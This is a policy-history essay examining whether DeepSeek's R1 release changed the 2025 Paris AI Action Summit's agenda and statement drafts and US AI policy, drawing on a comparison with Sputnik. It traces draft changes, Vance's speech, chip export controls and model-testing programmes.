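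The defence budget grew by about $2 billion, but Sputnik's part in this is much less certain. Annual spending on missiles had already risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957. The Gaither Committee, which Eisenhower had appointed in April 1957 to study civil defence, reported a month after Sputnik and called for an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Its alarming conclusions leaked to the press in December. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* attributes the budget increase to the satellite, the report and the Democrats' claims of a "missile gap".

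Eisenhower thought the extra money was unnecessary. Secret photographs from U-2 spy planes had convinced him that the Soviet Union was at most a few months ahead in long-range missiles, but he could not publish them, and he gave way to pressure without changing his mind. An event can therefore change what a government does even if its leader learns nothing from it, which is a good reason to judge positions by commitments rather than sincerity.

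Sputnik also led to the National Defense Education Act, which put federal money into science, mathematics and language teaching. In this case the advocates had been waiting for years. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, recalled in the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983) that the Senate had passed several bills for federal aid to schools, but all had failed in the House of Representatives amid disputes over race, religion and federal control. After the launch, McClure wrote to the committee's chairman, Lister Hill, that this was their opportunity. He also invented the act's title. "It was a horrible title, but it worked," he said, because nobody could attack a defence bill.

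Others had similar plans. Carl Elliott, the bill's House sponsor, had gone to Congress to create scholarships, a former aide recalled in WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*. Eisenhower's education secretary, Marion Folsom, remembered that before Sputnik went up, he and the president had decided to concentrate on mathematics and science.

The act's aim was decades old, but its text was new, and so was the commitment, which the administration expected to cost $1.6 billion over four years. Sputnik had broken a deadlock. The summary in the Senate Historical Office's *Stewart E. McClure* gives the impression that the act was an old bill with a new name, because it describes a bill that Congress was already considering. In the interview, however, McClure explained that the staff gathered proposals from scientific societies and other groups after the launch, and had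 a bill by January 1958.

The advocates did not get all they wanted. The education lobby had mainly demanded new school buildings and better pay for teachers, but the act concentrated on subjects that could be presented as defence. Congress also replaced the planned scholarships with loans. The advocates nearly missed their chance altogether. As Congress prepared to adjourn in 1958, TIME's *Education* reported that the cry for better education had been "reduced to a whisper" and that the bills were stuck in committee. Eisenhower signed the act on 2 September, eleven months after Sputnik. If R1 had effects of this kind, a summit held three weeks after its release was too early to show most of them.

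Sputnik, like R1, coincided with other news events. In September 1957 Eisenhower had sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce school desegregation, and the economy was weak. His approval rating fell from 79% in January to 57% in November. The pollster Claude Robinson concluded that the president's popularity had dropped during the summer and that Sputnik had not lowered it further.

### Does Washington need a rival?

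*Sputnik and the Race for Space* cites the historian Yanek Mieczkowski, who argues that most Americans did not panic in 1957. The alarm came mainly from politicians and journalists, and the defence industry and scientists joined in because they saw a chance to get more government money. In Robinson's survey, 40% of people had dismissed Sputnik without serious thought.

Pajot (2025), in *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, a paper for the French Institute of International Relations, saw much the same in the American reaction to DeepSeek. He called the comparison with Sputnik disproportionate because R1 improved on existing technology and did not threaten American leadership. He thought a better parallel was Silicon Valley's "feigned surprise" when the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip in 2023. In his view, Washington "regularly resorts to singling out an adversary" to make its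 technology sector grow, as it had earlier done with Russia and Japan.

The history of Sputnik only partly supports Pajot. Two of the senators who exploited it most, Lyndon Johnson and Stuart Symington, were leading candidates for the next Democratic presidential nomination. But the president spent months trying to calm the public, so "Washington" was not united. A politically useful rival can also be a real one, and Soviet rockets were more powerful than American officials had believed. Still, if Pajot is right about the habit, American politicians would have found another reason to talk about a race with China in February 2025 even if DeepSeek had released nothing. Their use of its name would then be weak evidence of whether R1 changed their policy.

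## Did DeepSeek change the summit's agenda or its statement?

France had chosen the summit's name, dates and main subjects by July 2024, six months before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek's influence on the Paris statement is harder to rule out, because officials were still rewriting it in January 2025. Early drafts contained firmer promises on AI safety than the final text, and these were removed in the weeks around R1's release. The timing makes it possible but unlikely that DeepSeek was the reason, and nothing in the wording suggests that it was.

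### French plans in 2024

In March 2024 an advisory commission gave President Macron a plan for AI in France. Macron later appointed one of its two chairs, Anne Bouverot, an engineer and business leader with a doctorate in AI, as his special envoy to organise the summit. The first chapter of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) is titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". The commission wrote that AI could not yet outdo people at everything and was even further from threatening humanity's survival. It called such dangers hypothetical and did not want them to dominate French policy, though it did want France to be able to test the most advanced systems so that it could see new risks coming. It worried more about a few countries and companies controlling the technology.

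The commission also had plans for the summit, which France had already agreed to host. It proposed founding a World AI Organization there, by treaty, with the power to set binding standards. It then named four other areas in which the summit could advance international cooperation. These proposals correspond closely to the five topics that EU officials later listed in the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025):

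| Commission's proposal, March 2024 | Summit topic |
|---|---|
| Computing power for developing countries | AI for public interest |
| An international study of AI's effects on jobs | Future of work |
| Shared data and an open, competitive AI industry | Innovation and culture |
| Common standards and tests for safe and secure AI | Trust in AI |
| A World AI Organization | Global governance |

Safety therefore had a place in the French plan, but as one subject among five. The commission dealt with culture elsewhere in its report.

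Bouverot explained the new approach on 19 July 2024 in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), a podcast. She said the word "safety" tends to focus attention on risks and so "prevent people from being on the front foot". She had chosen "action" because a third summit had to produce something concrete. She said the most important result would be "public interest AI", meaning help for countries that lacked computing power, data and training. She asked what a summit about frontier models would mean to ordinary people, and said she would rather discuss how AI could detect cancer or improve education. She had already fixed the outline of the programme: a weekend on AI and creation, a day for companies and researchers on 10 February, and a meeting of heads of state on the 11th. A week later, she repeated her call for action in Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI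 expert* (2024).

Bouverot said France did not want AI companies to add to the promises they had made at the earlier summits, but "we should take stock of what has been agreed". She was also following the work of the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

Pouget wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that France had "deprioritized" the risks from frontier models in favour of openness and innovation. He thought France was partly resisting an American and British attempt to treat AI as a security problem. The French commission suspected that warnings about extreme risks were helping to justify rules that would protect the large American companies. For example, it had criticised an American requirement for cloud companies to report foreigners who trained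 powerful models as a way to slow other countries down. France had also nearly stopped the EU's AI Act from passing by trying to weaken its rules on powerful models.

Pouget advised France to say what it would do about the risks rather than simply deny that they mattered. Tech Policy Press reported before the summit that some people who worked on AI safety were also uneasy and saw the new name as a sign that France cared more about growth.

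R1 therefore cannot have been the source of the summit's agenda. Even the fear of falling behind predated R1. In March 2024 the commission had written that the United States and China had made AI a pillar of their national strategies, and that France had to respond "or risk losing control of our future". It hoped France could be a "point of equilibrium" between the two.

### What could still change in late January

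DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's chart on 27 January, two weeks before the summit. The organisers could still invite speakers, and governments were still choosing whom to send. Beijing did not announce until 7 February that Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing would represent President Xi, Yuanyue Dang reported in the South China Morning Post.

The organisers invited Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, but on the eve of the summit it was unclear whether he would come, according to an Associated Press story republished by WebJosh. The story did not include the date of the invitation. If the organisers sent it after R1 came out, it is the best example of DeepSeek changing their plans. Even so, adding one guest to a meeting of over 1,000 people hardly supports New America's description of the agenda as "upended".

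DeepSeek affected what people talked about more than it affected the summit's agenda or statement. Hersey listed it with Trump's return and Stargate among the "huge recent talking points" that had helped the summit. On this view, the organisers were lucky that a meeting they had planned as a showcase for AI now had the world's attention.

The French organisers' message hardly changed. On 4 February, Fortune (2025) quoted Bouverot as saying "a few large players from a few countries" were driving AI, whereas France wanted "more inclusive development". She had said much the same in July. Clara Chappaz, the digital minister, said the public debates in Paris would show good uses of AI to "stoke confidence and speed up adoption". She had a domestic reason to want this, since 79% of French people in a recent poll said AI concerned them.

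One part of the programme did depart from the July 2024 plan. AI companies had promised in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks in time for Paris, and Bouverot had said that the summit should take stock. But the organisers left any follow-up by these companies out of the programme, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge critic of race rhetoric, said that companies presented their frameworks at events the participating organisations had hurriedly arranged in hotels around Paris, and that the *International AI Safety Report* was discussed in a back room.

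Neither commentary gives a date for the decision to leave the companies out. A programme of this size takes months to arrange, so the organisers probably decided before anyone was worried about DeepSeek. But the hasty arrangements in the hotels suggest that some people had expected a place on the official programme until quite late.

### The drafts of the statement

The best public record of how officials wrote the statement comes from the European Union. The European Commission needed the member states' permission to endorse even a non-binding text, and the Council, where those states meet, recorded each step. Two news organisations also obtained drafts.

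| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | The Commission tells member states that it intends to endorse the summit's statements. |
| 2 December | The member states authorise it to negotiate. |
| 13 December | MLex reports on a draft closing statement. |
| 14 January 2025 | National officials discuss a draft in Brussels. |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1, and Trump takes office. |
| 21 January | National officials discuss a draft again. |
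| 27 January | Technology shares fall. |
| 30 January | Date on the draft that Transformer later publishes. |
| 31 January | National officials hold their third discussion. |
| 4 February | The Commission submits what it calls the final version. |
| 6 February | The member states approve it. |
| 11 February | France publishes the statement with its first list of signatories. |

The December draft was the most ambitious that outsiders have described. *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) reports that the organisers hoped for an international consensus on how to govern AI and a new global forum to continue that work. The forum would have received contributions from three existing bodies: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries; the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada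 had founded; and the network of AI safety institutes.

This was already far short of the treaty organisation with binding standards that the French commission had wanted. The difference shows that expectations for the summit had fallen considerably before DeepSeek released even V3. It does not prove that France itself retreated, because the commission only advised the government.

In his later article on the summit, Hersey quoted another promise from "an early draft", without giving its date. In that draft the participants "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the companies' voluntary commitments. In the final text they merely "note" those commitments, which requires no further action. The difference matters because the commitments were voluntary. Monitoring would have required governments to find out whether companies were keeping their word, and governments could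 have embarrassed those that weren't.

The draft of 30 January, printed in full in Transformer's *Leaked*, no longer contains the promise. In it, the participants praise the meetings at Bletchley Park and Seoul and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", exactly as in the final statement. The draft also replaces the new forum with a reaffirmation of support for a global dialogue and a scientific panel, both of which the United Nations had already agreed to set up. It does not mention the safety institutes.

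| Subject | Earlier drafts | 30 January draft | EU version, 4–7 February | Final text, 11 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' voluntary commitments | "clear monitoring" (undated draft) | "note" | "note" | "note" |
| AI safety institutes | Contribute to the new forum (December) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Future talks on governance | New global forum (December) | UN dialogue and scientific panel | Same | Same |
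| Existing work on governance | Unknown | "take notes of efforts and discussions" elsewhere | "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" | Same as on 30 January |
| An AI race, or DeepSeek | Unknown | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Another omission may predate DeepSeek's January releases. In Seoul, governments had agreed to work out when the risks from a frontier model would become severe, and to develop proposals before the French summit. Transformer pointed out that the 30 January draft did not mention such thresholds. It is not known whether any earlier version did.

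The cuts went beyond safety. On 4 February, *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported that the latest EU papers had "scaled back again" what the summit would promise on human rights, jobs, the environment and governance. "Again" implies at least two rounds of cuts. The UN had also become more prominent and the OECD less so.

A pledge for employers that the French presidency prepared for the summit probably quotes one of the lost earlier versions of the summit's declaration. Asians in Tech's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* reproduces the pledge. In the quoted passage, the participants undertake "to protect human rights, fundamental freedoms and the environment" and to promote social justice. The pledge presents this as the text that countries adopted on 11 February, but the adopted text doesn't contain the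 passage. The corresponding sentence in the 30 January version mentions only the public interest, the digital divide and the UN's development goals. Human rights appear further down, among the subjects on which the participants want "a global reflection".

### After 30 January

If R1 had alarmed the governments negotiating the statement, the alarm should have been greatest after the market fall of 27 January. Yet they changed almost nothing in the last twelve days before France published the text. The AI Action Summit version of 11 February differs from the draft of 30 January in only a few details:

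- "Participants from XX countries" became "Participants from over 100 countries".
- A footnote limited the statement to civil uses of AI.
- Another footnote named the nine founding members of a new platform for public interest AI, among them France, Germany, India and Kenya.
- A third referred to an earlier UN summit on the information society.
- France added the list of signatories.

(Transformer may have left footnotes out when it copied the draft, in which case some of these were not changes at all.)

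Even the mistakes in English are the same in both versions. Participants hope to learn about AI's effect on jobs "though the creation of network of Observatories", and the copy on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada has the same wording.

For the sentence about existing work on governance, the EU's member states approved a version in which the participants had "worked towards a mapping" of the field. The summit instead adopted the wording of the 30 January draft, in which they "take notes" of discussions elsewhere. The adopted wording commits them to slightly less, but the difference has no obvious connection with China or competition.

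The EU's member states approved the statement quickly. The Council of the European Union's *Written Procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave them until noon on 6 February, little more than a day, to answer yes or no. Officials extended the deadline, and all the delegations had voted in favour by that evening, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Only Italy added a comment, saying it had too few details about the public interest platform to decide whether to join. Nothing in these documents suggests that R1 worried Europe's governments enough to make them reopen the text.

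No available version of the statement mentions DeepSeek or an AI race, and China is named only among the signatories. The participants look forward to the 2025 World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, but the 30 January draft already included it in a list of forthcoming meetings.

The participants say in the statement that their actions focus on "open AI models" and that they want to avoid "market concentration". France already had reasons to include both phrases before R1 was released. The French commission had recommended support for open AI and stronger competition policy in March 2024, and Pouget traced Macron's promotion of openness in AI back to at least 2018. The phrases might look like responses to R1 because it was a free Chinese model that had just frightened American technology companies.

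### How much time did R1 have?

Officials removed the safety institutes and the new forum sometime between 13 December and 30 January. R1 was public for only the last ten of those 48 days, and the market fall came on 27 January. V3 had been available since 25 December, but hardly anyone in government was discussing it then.

The window is probably a little narrower still, because national officials discussed a draft on 21 January, the day after R1's release, and that draft could hardly have been a response to it. So R1 could have influenced only the changes that officials made between that meeting and 30 January.

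The promise to monitor the companies is harder to date. If it was in the December draft, the same 48 days apply. If it was added in a mid-January version, R1 was public for a larger share of the time in which officials could have removed the promise. Either way, the promise was gone within ten days of R1's release. For R1 to have caused the removal, most governments would have had to notice the model, draw a lesson from it and send new instructions to their negotiators in that time.

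No published account of the negotiations mentions a government objecting that monitoring would burden the companies that had made commitments in Seoul but not DeepSeek, which had made none there. R1 might have led a government that feared Chinese competition to raise this objection, but the objection would not explain why officials also cut the language on human rights and the environment.

### Who wanted the safety promises out?

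The new American administration is a plausible influence on the statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that on the first day of the summit The Times reported three American conditions: the statement was not to mention existential risk, AI's effects on the environment, or the UN. This is a second-hand account of a newspaper report, but it comes closest to an inside description of the negotiations.

The drafts only partly support this account. The statement does not mention existential risk, but neither did the draft of 30 January. It does refer to the environment and repeatedly to the UN, whose role had grown during the drafting. If Washington set these conditions, France ignored those on the environment and the UN, and may have left out existential risk before Washington asked.

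American pressure could still have influenced the statement earlier and less directly. Trump won the election on 5 November, so everyone who worked on the December draft knew that his officials would be in office by the time of the summit. Drafters who hoped for an American signature had a reason to avoid subjects he disliked throughout the period in which the text grew weaker, which makes the election a more plausible explanation than R1. *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, introduces the decline of international work on safety with the words "Then came Trump and Paris". But the drafters also gave the UN more prominence, which they would not have done to please Trump.

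The size of the meeting explains that change much better. France wanted as many participants as possible to support the declaration, according to Agence Europe's *Paris welcomes Heads of State and European Commissioners for AI Summit* (2025). China, India, Kenya and Nigeria belong to the UN but not to the OECD. The safety institute network was even smaller. EPC notes that only ten countries and the EU had promised in Seoul to set up an institute and join the network, and that China had stayed out. Bouverot said in July 2024 that countries without an institute felt they did not understand what was going on in the others. To get about 60 signatures, it made sense to leave out a body that most signatories did not belong to.

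When a text is meant for more than 100 countries, negotiators usually cut whatever any of them dislikes. That would explain why the text was vague and why the cuts covered subjects as different as jobs, human rights and safety. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the British AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes".

France's preferences also mattered. Bouverot had ruled out new voluntary commitments in 2024, and shortly before the summit she dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", Transformer reported. As the host, France must at least have accepted the cuts, but its known position does not fully explain them. Bouverot had proposed in July to take stock of old commitments, which is close to the "clear monitoring" that later disappeared. EPC also counts France among the countries that had launched a safety institute since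 Seoul. Either France changed its mind about following up on the commitments, or it gave way to someone else.

Most likely, France never cared much about the safety passages and gave them up when it needed a text that a very large group could sign. The American election may have added to the pressure. R1 is the weakest of the possible causes, because it came so late and the cuts do not look like a response to Chinese competition.

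No negotiator seems to have published an account of who asked for which change. The Commission told member states only that it had revised the text "to reflect the feedback received from the delegations", without saying which delegations or what they wanted. The drafts of 14 and 21 January would answer much of the question, since both were written before any government could have responded to R1. If the promise to monitor the companies is missing from the draft of 21 January, DeepSeek had nothing to do with its removal.

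## Did DeepSeek change the American position?

DeepSeek changed little or nothing about the American position on regulation or the Paris statement. Donald Trump and JD Vance had taken their positions on AI rules before R1 existed, and the reported reasons for refusing to sign did not involve Chinese models. DeepSeek later had more effect on narrower matters, such as which foreign models the government tests and which software the Pentagon may use.

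### Promises from 2023 and 2024

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI "on Day One" (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican Party adopted the promise in its July 2024 platform, which called the order "dangerous" and said it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" (Defense One, 2024). The complaint about "Leftwing ideas" was probably aimed more at measures against discrimination than at those on catastrophic risk. According to Defense One, the order's results included safeguards for AI in decisions about government benefits and a rule against discrimination by AI in health programmes.

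The platform's passage on AI did not mention China, but critics had warned that the order put American dominance over rivals such as China at risk, according to the Washington Examiner (2024).

Vance set out his view at a Senate hearing on 11 July 2024, four days before Trump chose him as his running mate. He accepted that convincing chatbots could help predators approach children online, but he feared that this "legitimate concern" would be used to justify rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-732*). He was suspicious of chief executives who warned Congress about the dangers of AI when their companies already led the field. Axios' *Senate Commerce tries to boost AI and privacy before August recess* (2024) reported his scepticism the same day, which confirms that he held this view six months before R1.

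At the hearing, Eric Schmitt, a Republican senator from Missouri, asked whether heavy regulation could give adversaries with looser rules an advantage. "Of course," replied Morgan Reed of the App Association, which represents small software companies. Later that month Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that the United States could fall behind "in the AI race against China", according to the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*.

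Both senators made the argument without needing a strong Chinese model. Chinese models were much further behind that spring than they were after R1, and Schmitt even pointed out that private investment in AI was more than twice as high in the United States as in China.

Democrats were competing with China too. On 13 January 2025, a week before R1's release, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which let close allies buy advanced chips freely, capped exports to most other countries, and kept China shut out. The next day Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to offer federal land for large AI data centres. The two parties disagreed about safety reporting and discrimination, but both wanted to build data centres in the United States and keep the best chips from China.

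### The orders of 20 and 23 January

Trump had promised to revoke Biden's AI order, and he did so on 20 January, along with dozens of other orders. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, so the release cannot have been the reason.

Three days later he signed a replacement. The White House's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Fortune (2025) reported that he told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and suspend whatever conflicted with the new policy. He did not identify any policy that was holding developers back. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan.

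Trump signed this order four days before the market fall of 27 January. It is possible, though unlikely, that someone in the White House had noticed R1 by then, but the order's contents followed from the platform. Even the words "free from ideological bias" clearly resembled the campaign's earlier complaints about censorship and left-wing ideas. The administration had therefore committed itself to less regulation, and to writing a plan, before DeepSeek became a political issue.

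### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance addressed the summit on 11 February, in his first speech abroad as vice president. He spoke for fifteen and a half minutes and never named DeepSeek or China, as the full transcript shows in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

He began by saying that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said the United States would keep its AI the world's "gold standard" and wanted to be other countries' preferred partner. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that American AI had to remain free of ideological bias and censorship, and that the technology should make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

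He directed much of his criticism at Europe. He said the European Union's Digital Services Act made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that its data protection law cost small firms so much that some blocked European users. The United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, he said. He also complained that friendly countries were driving reliable power off their grids when AI needed more of it.

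Vance objected to regulation on different grounds from Sacks, who had argued two weeks earlier that rules would handicap American companies while China went without them. Vance said regulation protected large companies from new competitors, discouraged people from taking risks and gave governments a way to control speech. He came closest to describing a race when he said the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", but he did not say whom the United States had to beat, and went straight on to talk about power stations and chip factories.

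He spent less than two minutes on unnamed "hostile foreign adversaries" and "authoritarian regimes". He said they had used AI to rewrite history and censor speech, and had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. He promised to protect American chips and AI from theft. He also warned other countries against cheap, subsidised technology, citing surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. If a deal looked too good to be true, he said, they should remember that "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product".

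CSIS took this as a hint at China, and it is hard to read it any other way. The Daily Signal's sympathetic commentary *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) connected the passage with DeepSeek and the video app TikTok. The connection is plausible, since DeepSeek's chatbot was free and OpenAI was investigating whether the company had taken its data. But the first Trump administration had campaigned for years against Chinese 5G equipment, so Vance could have given nearly the same warning in 2020. The warning also fits DeepSeek's app better than R1's weights, which companies could run on their own machines.

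No part of Vance's speech depends on China having caught up. He called the United States "the leader in AI" and said it had every component of the technology, from chip design to applications. DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a briefing from an advisory firm, notes that he left out Taiwan, where most AI chips are made.

Vance had a good reason not to mention R1. He was asking other governments to choose American technology, and mentioning a free Chinese model that rivalled o1 would have weakened his case. His silence is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek did not influence him. The speech's similarity to earlier Republican statements is better evidence of that.

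| Subject | Before R1 | In Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules and large companies | Vance feared that rules would "entrench" incumbents (July 2024). | Governments should ask whether a rule helps the public or "the incumbent". |
| Innovation | The party said Biden's order "hinders AI Innovation" (July 2024). | Overregulation would deter people from taking risks. |
| Speech | Trump promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans (December 2023). | American AI will never restrict citizens' right to free speech. |
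| Children's safety | Vance worried that chatbots would help predators (July 2024). | Stopping predators is legitimate, but policing opinions is not. |
| Foreign rivals | Cruz and Schmitt warned of losing ground to China or other adversaries (July 2024). | Authoritarian regimes steal and misuse AI, but America leads. |

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote in *Emergency blog post* that some of the main themes of Vance's speech, including the warnings about overregulation and the commitment to American leadership, were roughly what people had expected. Vance was unusually blunt towards his European hosts, but most of what he said about AI was already predictable in December.

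### Why the United States did not sign

The American delegation gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. Other accounts of its objections are fairly consistent. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* cited a Politico report that the delegation objected to the call for "sustainable and inclusive" AI. CSIS also mentioned diversity and an excessive focus on multilateralism, or cooperation through international bodies. DGA Group listed AI's environmental impact and the references to the United Nations. A Times article reposted by Storyfa said American officials had tried to remove such language.

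These objections match what Trump was doing at home. On his first day in office he had ordered an end to federal diversity programmes and begun withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement. Three weeks later, the French asked his vice president to endorse a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, whose title alone conflicted with both policies.

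Outsiders anticipated the refusal. When Transformer published the draft of 30 January, it questioned whether the administration would sign a text so concerned with diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. PYMNTS reported that a source close to the organisers suggested the organisers had expected the Americans to abstain, and attributed this to Washington's resistance to strict regulation. That explanation is less convincing, because the statement contained no binding rules.

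According to DGA Group, the American delegation wanted the statement to criticize China, but the drafters left the criticism out. This is the only reported American demand that concerned China, and the firm did not give the proposed wording or its source. If the report is right, rivalry with China may have contributed to the American refusal to sign. But France could hardly have agreed to the demand, because it wanted China to sign. American diplomats had also been seeking criticism of China in international texts long before R1, and nothing connects this demand with DeepSeek.

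The refusal also had few downsides for Washington. The declaration was not binding, and Trump's supporters were unlikely to mind a quarrel with European leaders over the word "inclusive".

### Washington signs in New Delhi

The United States did endorse the declaration from the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026. Greater Kashmir's *AI Impact Summit 2026 ends with New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the text, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

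Parts of the New Delhi Declaration sound like the Paris statement. The signatories agreed that the benefits of AI must be "equitably shared across humanity", in the words of News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's state broadcaster. Its seven headings include "Democratizing AI resources" and "access for social empowerment", according to MeriTalk. Other parts suited Washington better. The declaration is not binding, and MeriTalk saw in it a shift towards voluntary safety measures. Odisha Bytes' *India Calls For 'AI For All'* (2026) noted its emphasis on national sovereignty.

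The Trump administration was therefore willing to join China in signing a vague text about sharing AI fairly. Chinese developers were still only months behind. If competition from companies like DeepSeek had been the obstacle in Paris, it should have been an obstacle in New Delhi too.

The administration had not become keener on international rules either. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* (2025) described an American statement to the UN Security Council in 2025 as a sharper break than the refusal in Paris, where officials had not explicitly rejected global governance. The most likely explanation is that Washington objected in Paris to particular words and to the role of the UN, and that India offered a text without those problems. Washington may also have been more willing to please India than France.

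### Chip exports after R1

DeepSeek was more likely to change American policy on chips, because R1's release had led people to ask how a Chinese company had obtained so many of them. At the end of January 2025, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House select committee on China cited DeepSeek when they urged the White House to consider restricting sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip.

In April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion as a result. Officials said they were worried that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The day after Nvidia disclosed the decision, the select committee published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report accusing DeepSeek of spying, stealing and evading export controls.

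The restriction on the H20 looks more like an effect of DeepSeek than anything Vance said in Paris. It was a new commitment, it hurt a powerful American company, and legislators had cited R1 when they asked for it. But the Biden administration had reportedly considered restricting the H20 too, and the government did not give DeepSeek as its reason. R1 may have brought forward a decision that was already likely.

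The restriction did not last. In July 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for 25%. The Commerce Department turned this into a formal rule in January 2026. Supporters argued that it was better for Chinese developers to depend on American chips than on Huawei's.

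R1 can support either stopping or resuming Nvidia chip sales to China. Someone who thinks DeepSeek succeeded because it had the chips will want to stop the sales, while someone who thinks it became efficient because chips were scarce may want to resume them. The administration stopped the sales and then allowed them again within four months. Trade talks with Beijing and lobbying by Nvidia explain the reversal better than anything Washington had learned about DeepSeek.

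The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries that faced caps. Nvidia had made similar complaints in January, before R1 came out.

### Bans and tests

Members of Congress reacted quickly to DeepSeek. On 29 January 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced a bill to cut off nearly all cooperation with China on AI. A week later two members of the House, one from each party, proposed banning DeepSeek's app from government devices. Neither bill became law in that form, but in December 2025 Congress included a narrower measure in its annual defence act, requiring the Pentagon to keep AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer off its systems.

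DeepSeek clearly caused this measure, since the law names it, but legislators were applying an established policy to a new company. Congress had restricted federal purchases of Huawei's equipment in 2018 and banned TikTok from federal devices in 2022.

The government's testing of AI models changed more. Under Biden, the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department had made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The next month, in its AI action plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models too, including for censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's views, and CAISI started with DeepSeek's models.

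There was no comparable public programme before R1, and the release of a widely used Chinese model is the obvious reason to start one. Other Chinese models were also improving, so the government might eventually have begun such tests anyway. Still, this is probably the clearest case of DeepSeek changing what the American government did about AI safety. It led to more testing, which most people who cited R1 against regulation had not asked for.

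### The AI action plan

The White House published the plan as *Winning the Race* on 23 July 2025. It called for fewer federal rules, faster permits for data centres and exports of complete American AI systems to friendly countries. Trump had ordered the plan six months earlier, before the market fall, so DeepSeek could have influenced its contents but not the decision to write it.

Companies tried to influence those contents in March, when the government invited comments. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek showed "our lead is not wide and is narrowing", and asked for protection from state AI laws and permission to train on copyrighted material. Anthropic instead cited R1 to call for government testing and tighter controls on chips. It reported that in Anthropic's tests the model had answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner was obviously malicious.

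OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted most of these things before DeepSeek gave them a new example to cite. OpenAI's economic blueprint, published on 13 January 2025, a week before R1, called for national rules in place of a patchwork of state laws. It also warned that investment might otherwise go to projects backed by China. Anthropic had long supported export controls.

The plan's support for open-weight models may owe more to DeepSeek. The White House said such models had strategic value and wanted American ones to become global standards. That goal became more urgent when developers everywhere were downloading a free Chinese model. But Andreessen Horowitz and other Trump supporters had defended open models throughout 2024, and Biden's Commerce Department had decided against restricting them. The administration adopted a position that was already popular, though it had a better argument for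 it than a year earlier.

### Overriding the states

The hardest test of the race argument was the fight over state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that differing state rules would help China win the AI race.

Technology companies had made the same complaint about privacy law at the July 2024 hearing. Reed told the U.S. Senate committee that he did not want "31 flavors" of a privacy bill and that a small business could not be expected to ask every customer which state they lived in. Vance was less hostile to the states. He said they sometimes did something "really smart" and sometimes "very stupid", and that Congress could learn from both before passing a national law.

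In 2025 the administration took a harder line than Vance had in that exchange. This can be explained without DeepSeek, since states were considering hundreds of AI bills and the companies that would have to obey them were lobbying for a single national standard.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. Republican governors and senators had objected to losing the power to protect children and artists, and the threat from China did not persuade them. In December Trump acted without Congress and ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot repeal those laws by itself.

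## Did DeepSeek change the positions of France and the European Union?

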